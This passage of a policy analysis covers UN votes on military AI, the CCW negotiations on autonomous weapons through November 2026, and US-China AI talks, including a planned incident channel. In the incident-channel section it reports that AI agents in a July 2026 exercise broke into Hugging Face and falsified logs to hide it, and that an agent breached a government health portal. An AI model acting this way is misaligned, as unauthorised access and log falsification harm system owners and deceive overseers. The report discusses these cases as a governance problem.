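The change of US administration in January 2025 probably mattered more than the wording. Bruun and colleagues list it first among the likely causes of the new American and Israeli votes on autonomous weapons, along with greater geopolitical tension and national objections to the text. Klare links the vote on military AI to President Trump's stated aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The shift extended beyond AI. On the same day in December 2025, the United States and Israel cast the only votes against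 a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* found that the new American position showed in the committee's voting results that autumn.

Washington has made much the same objection about civilian AI. In February 2026 it voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel, although the panel is not allowed to study military uses. At the Security Council in September 2026, an American representative rejected global governance of AI development and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report. The no votes of 2025 are therefore weaker evidence that states wanted to shield military systems in particular than they first appear, because a government that objects to any UN role in governing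 AI would have voted the same way even with no military programme to protect.

Argentina's position shifted similarly. In May 2023, it and other countries submitted a draft treaty protocol on autonomous weapons to the CCW's expert group. By December 2025, after its own change of government, it was abstaining on both general texts and opposing the nuclear one.

### The June 2026 exchange in Geneva

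The exchanges convened under resolution 80/58 took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN gathering of their kind on military AI, and *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats them as a new forum for norms on the subject.

The United States' absence mattered because its own military's use of AI was an obvious subject for the meeting. American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. That system and software that recommends courses of action to commanders were both relevant to the meeting, and both could fall outside the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons.

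Many participants argued that such tools speed up combat decisions and leave less time for informed human judgment. They saw a greater risk of unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths, and some worried about compliance with international humanitarian law. Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, but many speakers insisted that humans, not machines, must make decisions about nuclear weapons.

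Participants considered responses ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, but they did not agree on any of them. Klare writes that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Most participants agreed that further consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next. By late October the UN was launching an initiative on the military uses of AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

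Russia and the United States both voted against the meeting, but only Russia attended. Attending allowed Russia to argue against binding rules. By staying away, the United States avoided lending the meeting its authority but gave up the chance to answer criticism of its own targeting tools.

### What seven governments accept and what they refuse

The United States accepts talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW, where it has a veto. In early October 2026 it proposed a five-year process there to draft a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reported. It refuses a binding instrument. It has also stayed out of the General Assembly's discussions of wider military uses, rejecting even three days of informal exchange in Geneva, probably because it has no veto in the Assembly.

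Israel's opposition has grown over the same period. It abstained on the autonomous weapons text in 2024, then opposed all three resolutions in December 2025 and the call for negotiations in October 2026. In November it also opposed binding measures at the CCW conference, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Yet Israeli diplomats work on the text in the expert group. One of their reservations there is a drafting question that a government could raise in good faith. They ask whether "context-appropriate human control and judgment" would be necessary during the design, deployment and use of a weapon, or only some of these.

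Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 it and North Korea were the only states to oppose resolution 79/239 in committee, though the text asked for little more than a report. Russia too discusses autonomous weapons in the CCW's expert group, but it refuses binding rules and has voted against each step the Assembly has taken on military AI more broadly.

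On civilian AI, by contrast, Russia wants the UN to do more. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft that calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes its monopolisation by a few states and companies. The draft explicitly excludes military applications, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47.

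Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the Russian draft, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The reported disputes were over sharing technology, development aid and the UN's role in AI discussions, not the military exclusion. Few states practise conditional engagement as openly as Russia, which within about a year voted against three days of UN talks on military AI and sponsored a UN text on AI that leaves the military out.

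China's position is less clear. It neither opposed 80/58 nor abstained on it, so it either voted for the text or did not vote. It abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity, because it says it favours a legally binding instrument "when conditions have matured". China can hold that position indefinitely, since it also decides when conditions have matured.

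Chinese diplomats call for more in speeches than China supports in votes. At the Security Council in September 2026 they called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, CNews reported, and Ambassador Fu Cong criticised attempts by "some major powers" to preserve their technological lead through monopoly. The following month China did not support the Assembly's call to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. In November, however, it voted for the Russian draft on civilian AI, as did Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). China thus supports UN talks most firmly when they concern civilian AI.

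India has become less opposed in the Assembly. It voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in committee in 2023, but in 2025 it did not vote against or abstain on either 80/57 or 80/58, and it was not among the five opponents of the 2026 text. It did explain its position on both 2025 texts, as governments often do when they have reservations about a resolution they are not opposing. In the CCW, it wants a narrow definition of autonomous weapons and, like Israel, has questioned the wording on human control. India therefore accepts discussion in both forums but has resisted language that might widen the duties on its own forces.

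Britain and France are the most open of the seven on conventional military AI. Both co-sponsored 80/58, and neither opposed 80/57 or abstained on it. France went further in October 2026, when it joined about 50 countries in calling it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force.

Britain and France's openness does not extend to nuclear weapons. Both voted against the nuclear resolution, although in 2022 they had joined the United States in pledging to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution's demand for human oversight therefore largely matched their declared policy. They may have objected to its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to how broadly it required oversight, since it covered whole communications networks and not just the launch decision. Either objection would be compatible with the pledge, but would also mean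 that Britain and France, which helped put other states' military AI on the Assembly's agenda, prefer to set the rules for their own most dangerous systems themselves.

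## What happened when states tried to negotiate on autonomous weapons?

The UN General Assembly can only recommend rules on autonomous weapons, whereas the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can make binding ones, so governments that want a treaty have kept returning to the CCW's meetings in Geneva. States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons or their remnants. There are now five protocols, and binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably become the sixth. The last protocol to ban a new kind of weapon, blinding lasers, dates from 1995, and the most recent protocol, on clearing unexploded munitions, from 2003.

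A majority of the 128 parties cannot vote to drop the consensus rule, because each conference must first agree on its own agenda and rules. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority can require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus, so one objector could still block it.

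By September 2026, 70 parties supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Although they were a majority, they sought their mandate from the Review Conference, which meets every five years and where any party could refuse it. They probably saw little point in forcing negotiations that Russia or the United States could block at the last step.

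### The mandate for 2024 to 2026

Governments held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before they created the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then slowly expanded the group's mandate. In December 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the United Nations (2022) recorded. In November 2023 they told it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".

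An element here is a passage that could go into either a treaty or a political declaration. The mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025), kept both options open with the phrase "without prejudging its nature". It also mentioned "other possible measures", so a government could work on the elements for three years and still argue against having any instrument. Opponents had several chances to object, because the group had to agree on the elements and adopt its report by consensus, then send the report to a conference that also decides by consensus.

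The group met formally for 30 days over the three years. In 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a single draft called the rolling text, which he revised until the final session in 2026. Governments accepted passages provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Diplomats often work this way because it lets them trade a concession in one paragraph for a gain in another. It also allowed a delegation to accept a sentence for two years and then reject it in the last week.

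By September 2025, 42 parties said the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". Brazil delivered their joint statement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and the group later published it as Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025). The 42 acknowledged that the text was unfinished and proposed to settle the remaining issues during negotiations. France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states among them. Britain, China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States did not sign, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Türkiye.

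The 42 states had little opportunity to press their case that year. Three regional groups had failed to find a candidate to chair the parties' annual meeting in November 2025. The Ugandan ambassador eventually took the post on the understanding that there would be no general debate, and the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

### Weapons that a definition leaves out

A government can keep its own weapons out of a future agreement by narrowing the description of an autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the expert talks, revised that description on 3 September 2025 and again the next day, then issued a separate note on weapons' "critical functions" on 5 September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

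By December the draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025). It included "identify" for India, Japan and Singapore, and kept "lethal" for China, Israel, Russia and the United States. In return, the states that had wanted to delete "lethal" got an explanatory note much like one the ICRC had suggested. Under the note, a weapon is not excluded merely because someone can use it to injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone.

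Israel's Harpy drone is a good test of this wording. It circles until it detects an enemy radar's signal, then dives into the transmitter. Because the target is a machine, a strict reading of "lethal" might have excluded the Harpy, even though the radar's crew could die. The note on lethality makes that argument much harder. An advocate of excluding the drone could also argue that humans had already identified the target by programming in the signals to look for. A second note addresses this by including weapons whose operators set the target's parameters in advance.

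Many weapons would stay outside the definition. A missile that flies to a tank its operator has picked would be excluded because it does not select the target. A drone that finds and picks the tank itself would also be excluded if it cannot fire until a soldier taps "approve", even if the soldier has only two seconds and a blurred picture to go on. The same drone would probably count if it had a switch for fully automatic attack, since the definition depends on what a weapon "can" do.

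Critics complained that the expert group's work also left out software that proposes targets, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a report by the German outlet heise online. They cited the Israeli army's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. They also said governments had paid too little attention to the use of autonomous weapons against a state's own population away from any battlefield, which a treaty about armed conflict is poorly suited to restrict.

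A third note in the December draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any. A government could accept the definition and then ask for an exemption. The United States, for example, might ask to exempt Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. That request might be reasonable, because a gun shooting at missiles over open sea endangers few civilians. But the draft has no test for which exemptions are reasonable, so exemptions could narrow the definition considerably after everyone had agreed to it.

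The dispute over "context-appropriate human control and judgment" was about what states must do with the weapons that remain covered. The phrase means that how much control a weapon needs depends on the situation, so a weapon in a crowded city needs more than one at sea. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC saw such control as a legal requirement, the United States saw it as guidance, and Israel and India had doubts about the wording.

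On the principle, the December draft was closer to Austria's position. It described human judgment and control as "needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. It listed ways to achieve this, such as limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensuring someone can deactivate the weapon in time. But the draft used only "should" for these measures, which marks a recommendation in such texts.

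The draft's prohibitions had more force than its measures on human control, but they would ban only autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully, and using such weapons is already unlawful. The measures on human control were therefore the part most likely to change what armed forces do. Russia told other parties in September 2026 that each state should decide on the "specific forms and methods" of control for itself, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

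### The expert report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, at the end of its last session. Human Rights Watch reported that some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes to widely supported passages. Delegates removed references to the design and development of weapons and a reference to ethical considerations. They also narrowed the standard for lawful use from international law to international humanitarian law.

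All three passages had been in the December draft. The words on design and development mattered because engineers decide much of what a commander can control long before anyone fires the weapon. The narrower reference to law mainly affects human rights law, which can protect civilians in places such as occupied towns, where soldiers also act as police. In den Bosch described the standard in the final text as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many lawyers treat as another name for humanitarian law but others understand more broadly, so this cut may be slightly smaller than Human Rights Watch suggested.

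Human Rights Watch also reported that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft contained none of those words. Either delegates restored them in 2026 and then cut them again, or the group had removed them before the final session, not in the last-minute edits of September.

American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes and removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026). The closest passage in the December draft was less strict and called for a human assessment of legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A strict rule would have fitted poorly with the draft's definition of autonomous weapons, because a weapon would hardly count as autonomous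 if a human had to check every target.

Governments responded to the report the following week, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". Austria said the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The states that had wanted least from the report were the most comfortable with it. Russia welcomed it, saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions".

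The report was still of some use to the treaty's supporters. It included an agreed description of the weapons and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, a point the United States had disputed a year earlier. Human Rights Watch considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, told a forum in New York that it was "the floor", not the ceiling, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

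The experts recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, on the "possible modalities" of the group's future work, but they did not recommend negotiations. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. China hoped for "a mutually acceptable mandate" and Britain for one that could "command broad support", wording that allowed for either negotiation or further deliberation.

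### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for weapons that kill without human control or accountability, ABC News reported. The seven wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) distinguishes a one-year plan, which a dozen states supported, from a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority backed early in the week. The seven states' proposal was probably the one-year plan. The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

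On the first morning, 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda, and the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, halted the formal session before noon, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

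The objection affected the whole week. Delegates did much of their work in closed informal meetings, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, a copy of an AFP report. Outsiders had had more access to the earlier work. In den Bosch, for instance, held an online consultation for observers in January, according to Acheson (2026), *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. In November even Egypt, which has signed the CCW but is not a party to it, was shut out, and its delegation shouted at the president on the last day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian.

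Closed meetings leave few records, and the fullest account of the drafts is Løvold's. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his article is openly critical of the result. He gives this sequence:

| Time | Wording under discussion | What supporters of a treaty gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | For those who wanted a treaty within a year, a year or more |
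| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Nothing yet, but every operative part was now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" | New rules as the main purpose |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a treaty |
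| Later that night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise that part of it would bind |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and any stated content |

News agencies confirm the beginning and end of this sequence. AFP saw the draft of the "framework protocol" and described it in much the same terms. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was trying to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures, which fits the drafts of Friday night. Several outlets reported the final verb and the open question of legal force. Løvold is the only source for the exact order of the texts between Friday evening and 3:30.

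Thursday's alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate. If the conference had chosen it, the group would have returned to the task it had completed about eleven weeks earlier. Friday's draft was better for the treaty's supporters in that it kept both "negotiate" and "protocol". But a protocol that mainly codifies existing law would require little of a government that says it already obeys that law.

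The change from "protocol" to "instrument" weakened the mandate most. A protocol to the CCW is a treaty, whereas an instrument can be a declaration or a set of guidelines. The American proposal for non-binding guidelines would fit within the final mandate, but the majority's original plan would have ruled it out. The phrase "by consensus" had less effect, since the parties would have worked that way anyway.

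The words "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped from the mandate. Russia reportedly objected to them, although the CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". They would have guaranteed some limits on weapons even in a non-binding text. Without them, the instrument had no required content, and governments could fulfil the mandate with a document about training and good practice.

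"Elaborate" is a stronger word than it sounds in English. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted the treaty in December 2024, though that mandate specified a convention. Giving up "negotiate" in Geneva mattered mainly because the word would have committed governments to bargaining over a text. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

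### Who refused what

Most accounts hold Russia responsible for the last change of verb. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, disagreed, insisting that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind Russia.

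Løvold blames Russia and the United States together in his headline. That is fair for the binding protocol, which both opposed, along with Israel, but less fair for the word "negotiate", where he names only Russia as objecting. The United States did not have to cast the final veto, and it is impossible to know whether it would have accepted the word if Russia had. A state that opposes binding rules can be helpful over drafting without risking such rules when another state is sure to object.

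The United States and Russia did not get everything they wanted, as Løvold claims. The Americans wanted five years and got two, with a binding result still possible. Russia wanted a forum for discussions but agreed to help write an instrument by a fixed date. Both kept the power to stop that instrument from becoming law, which mattered most to them.

Reports conflict on where some American allies stood. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a new binding law who argued for a non-binding deal. According to IBTimes UK, NPR placed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. The German foreign ministry told heise online that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting another mandate that could win consensus. That position probably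 explains the conflict, since a reporter could describe a government that holds it as either a supporter or an opponent. The ministry's statement is the best evidence of the three because it comes directly from a government, but it settles the matter only for Germany.

### An achievement or an empty mandate

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", but said the glass was either half full or half empty because Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year. She urged governments to start working on the strongest possible instrument as early as Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Thöni was most pleased with the two-year limit. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according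 to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Campaigners criticized the agreement much more harshly. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). He urged frustrated states to take the issue to another forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said governments can agree on treaties in 15 months, so she saw no need for the five years the United States had proposed.

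The wording of successive mandates gives Nakamitsu some support. In 2021 the parties asked the experts for "possible measures", in 2023 for "elements of an instrument" and in 2026 for an instrument. Each request was larger than the last, and the group completed the second with every party's consent. But the parties had asked for the elements preferably before the end of 2025, and the group took until the last night of its final session in September 2026 to finish them. To meet the new deadline, it must write the whole instrument in less time than it spent on the elements.

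Tegmark is right about the part of the mandate that matters most to him, because no government that opposed binding rules before the conference had to accept them there, or even accept them as the aim. The mandate does require a text by 2028 and allows for a protocol. But states will decide on the text's legal force when it is finished, and Russia, Israel and the United States will each be able to block a protocol then without breaking any promise they made in 2026.

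## How far do the United States and China open their most advanced AI to talks?

The United States and China also hold direct talks on AI, where no third country can block or outvote them. Their companies build most of the world's frontier systems, so a limit that both governments accepted would cover most leading models. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed on a channel for incident warnings, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

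### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides announced no joint result and held no second round before President Biden left office.

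Biden and Xi achieved more when they met in Lima that November. In its account of the meeting, the White House affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China made the same point in its own account. The commitment probably required neither government to give up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. But it concerned one specific decision, and both governments put it in writing.

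In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a month earlier the American developer Anthropic had released Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in both countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold such discussions "because we are in the lead", and doubted they would be the same if China were as far ahead, according to *China Economy* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report.

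By July the governments had announced few details of the talks. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that talks would still help Washington see where Chinese AI was heading and where it was vulnerable, Chow reported. That is a sensible reason to talk, but Chinese officials can reason the same way, and if both governments hope to learn each other's weaknesses, both will be careful about what they disclose.

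In September, the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent worked with Chinese officials on an incident channel, Berkowitz reported. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced the channel and a dialogue on the "risks and benefits related to SI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.

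China welcomed the talks but described them differently from the White House. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The White House had said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", but Guo spoke of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". He also wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance, which Washington rejects.

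In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He made no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was tightening limits on Chinese computing power while he prepared the AI talks.

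Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his summit speech, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). These statements are compatible if Trump opposes rules set by international bodies but would accept some that he and Xi agree on themselves. Neither government has published any such guardrails.

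### What each side offers and withholds

The table gives each government's position on six subjects, in its own words where possible. The Chinese quotations come from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | More "communication and coordination" against safety risks |
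| Testing of new models | An exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" | Nothing specific in the Shenzhen account |
| Human control | "Human judgment firmly in command" | AI that "always remains under human control" |
| Limits on development or its pace | "We must stay ahead" | None offered in Shenzhen |
| Sharing of technology | Tighter controls on chips and remote access | Opposes the new American controls |
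| Inspection by the other side | None offered | None offered |

Exchanging testing practices is much less intrusive than inspection. An American evaluator could explain that it tests a model by counting how often it breaks into a simulated company network. Chinese evaluators could then build a similar test for Chinese models, but they would not learn how any American model had scored or be able to check whether an American company had run the test. Detailed tests can show developers which abilities to aim for, so both governments have a reason to keep the exchange general.

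Bessent has suggested that later talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, Anadolu Agency reported. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit also limited their concern about weapons to non-state actors. With this agenda, the United States and China could cooperate against an amateur who uses AI to attack a power station without discussing how their own cyber forces might do the same.

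Some specialists think the two governments cannot go much further for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. He still saw the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, a step that makes misreading less likely without limiting weapons. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home. On that view, any safety gain would come from what each government requires of its own companies.

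### The reported understanding on military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

The first version covers every military decision in which AI takes part, even a Phalanx gun's automatic fire at incoming missiles. Neither president is likely to have meant to give up such weapons. The later versions cover only "major" actions or operations, which is more likely what the two men had in mind. Udinmwen pointed out that the governments would still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

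Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Suppose software proposes 300 targets for the first night of an air campaign and a general approves the list with one signature. This would satisfy Bessent's account because a human was involved in launching the operation, even if nobody had looked closely at most of the targets. A naval drone that fired without orders on a single patrol boat could start a war, though few people would call one shot a major military operation.

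China has publicly confirmed much less than Bessent reported. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was Xi's proposal, not a record of an agreement between the two men, and it does not mention armed forces. It gives Chinese officers no instructions, though one could argue that "always" includes war. VOA later noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting. According to Frudd, the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked for further comment.

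Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin did put another security matter in writing that day, jointly declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The comparison with military AI is a little unfair, because the nuclear powers had used that sentence before, while a sentence on military AI would have needed definitions that diplomats had not worked out.

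Bessent's account of the understanding has some support. Xi had accepted a narrower version for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Beijing does not seem to have denied what Bessent said. But the September disagreement over the dialogue's name is a reason for caution, because there too an American report of an agreement went further than China's public language. The safest reading is that Trump and Xi discussed human control and did not disagree, and that Bessent then gave the American version of the conversation.

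An unwritten understanding can still be useful. American diplomats can cite it in the next round and ask their Chinese counterparts to put it in writing. If either government later announced a weapon designed to start attacks without human approval, the other could accuse it of breaking its word. Political promises can also change what armed forces do without a treaty. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and both largely followed through. But both had publicly named the kinds of weapons they meant, so their officers knew what to remove and the other side knew what to look for.

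Trump and Xi have published no agreed words that a court or a general could apply, and nothing suggests they meant to create a legal duty. A spoken promise can bind a state under international law. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation, but that assurance was specific and the minister had recorded it in his own minutes.

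Such a vague understanding is also unlikely to restrain commanders under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders in wartime could come to rely on AI's recommendations. American officers face the same pressure. On 30 September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd reported that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the American armed forces have not passed.

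### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have published no rules for it. Its details were still unsettled on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the Brazilian report *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* in Veja.

The channel might help keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken the break-in for an American attack.

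A government has to hear about an incident before it can warn anyone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The companies may also be slow to find out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. California's 2025 law on frontier models gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which is much too long when an agent may still be active in another country's networks.

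The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notification. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce more warnings than Chan's, many of them about trivial intrusions, but some warnings under Chan's would arrive after the harm had occurred. A workable rule might require a short notice whenever an agent still has unauthorised access to the other country's systems, and a fuller report only when the harm is serious.

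Someone must also be able to understand the warning and act on it. Triolo suggested that each side assign technical staff to the channel, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulator. If a Chinese laboratory's agent entered an American hospital's computers, the hospital would need to know which accounts and addresses the agent was using and how to shut it out, but not how the laboratory had trained the model. The laboratory could therefore keep most of its commercial secrets.

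The hardest detail to protect is how the agent got in. If it exploited an unknown flaw in widely used software, the hospital needs to know about the flaw, but a government that learns of it can use it for spying. The notifying government may also have been saving the same flaw for its own intelligence service. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

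The other government might not believe even a prompt and detailed warning. A warning is mainly useful for showing that an intrusion was an accident, but a government that had attacked on purpose would have every reason to make the same claim. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel should work best for accidents and for attacks by criminals whom both governments want to stop. Neither government is likely to use it to report its own attacks.

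### Would an incident in a military system count?

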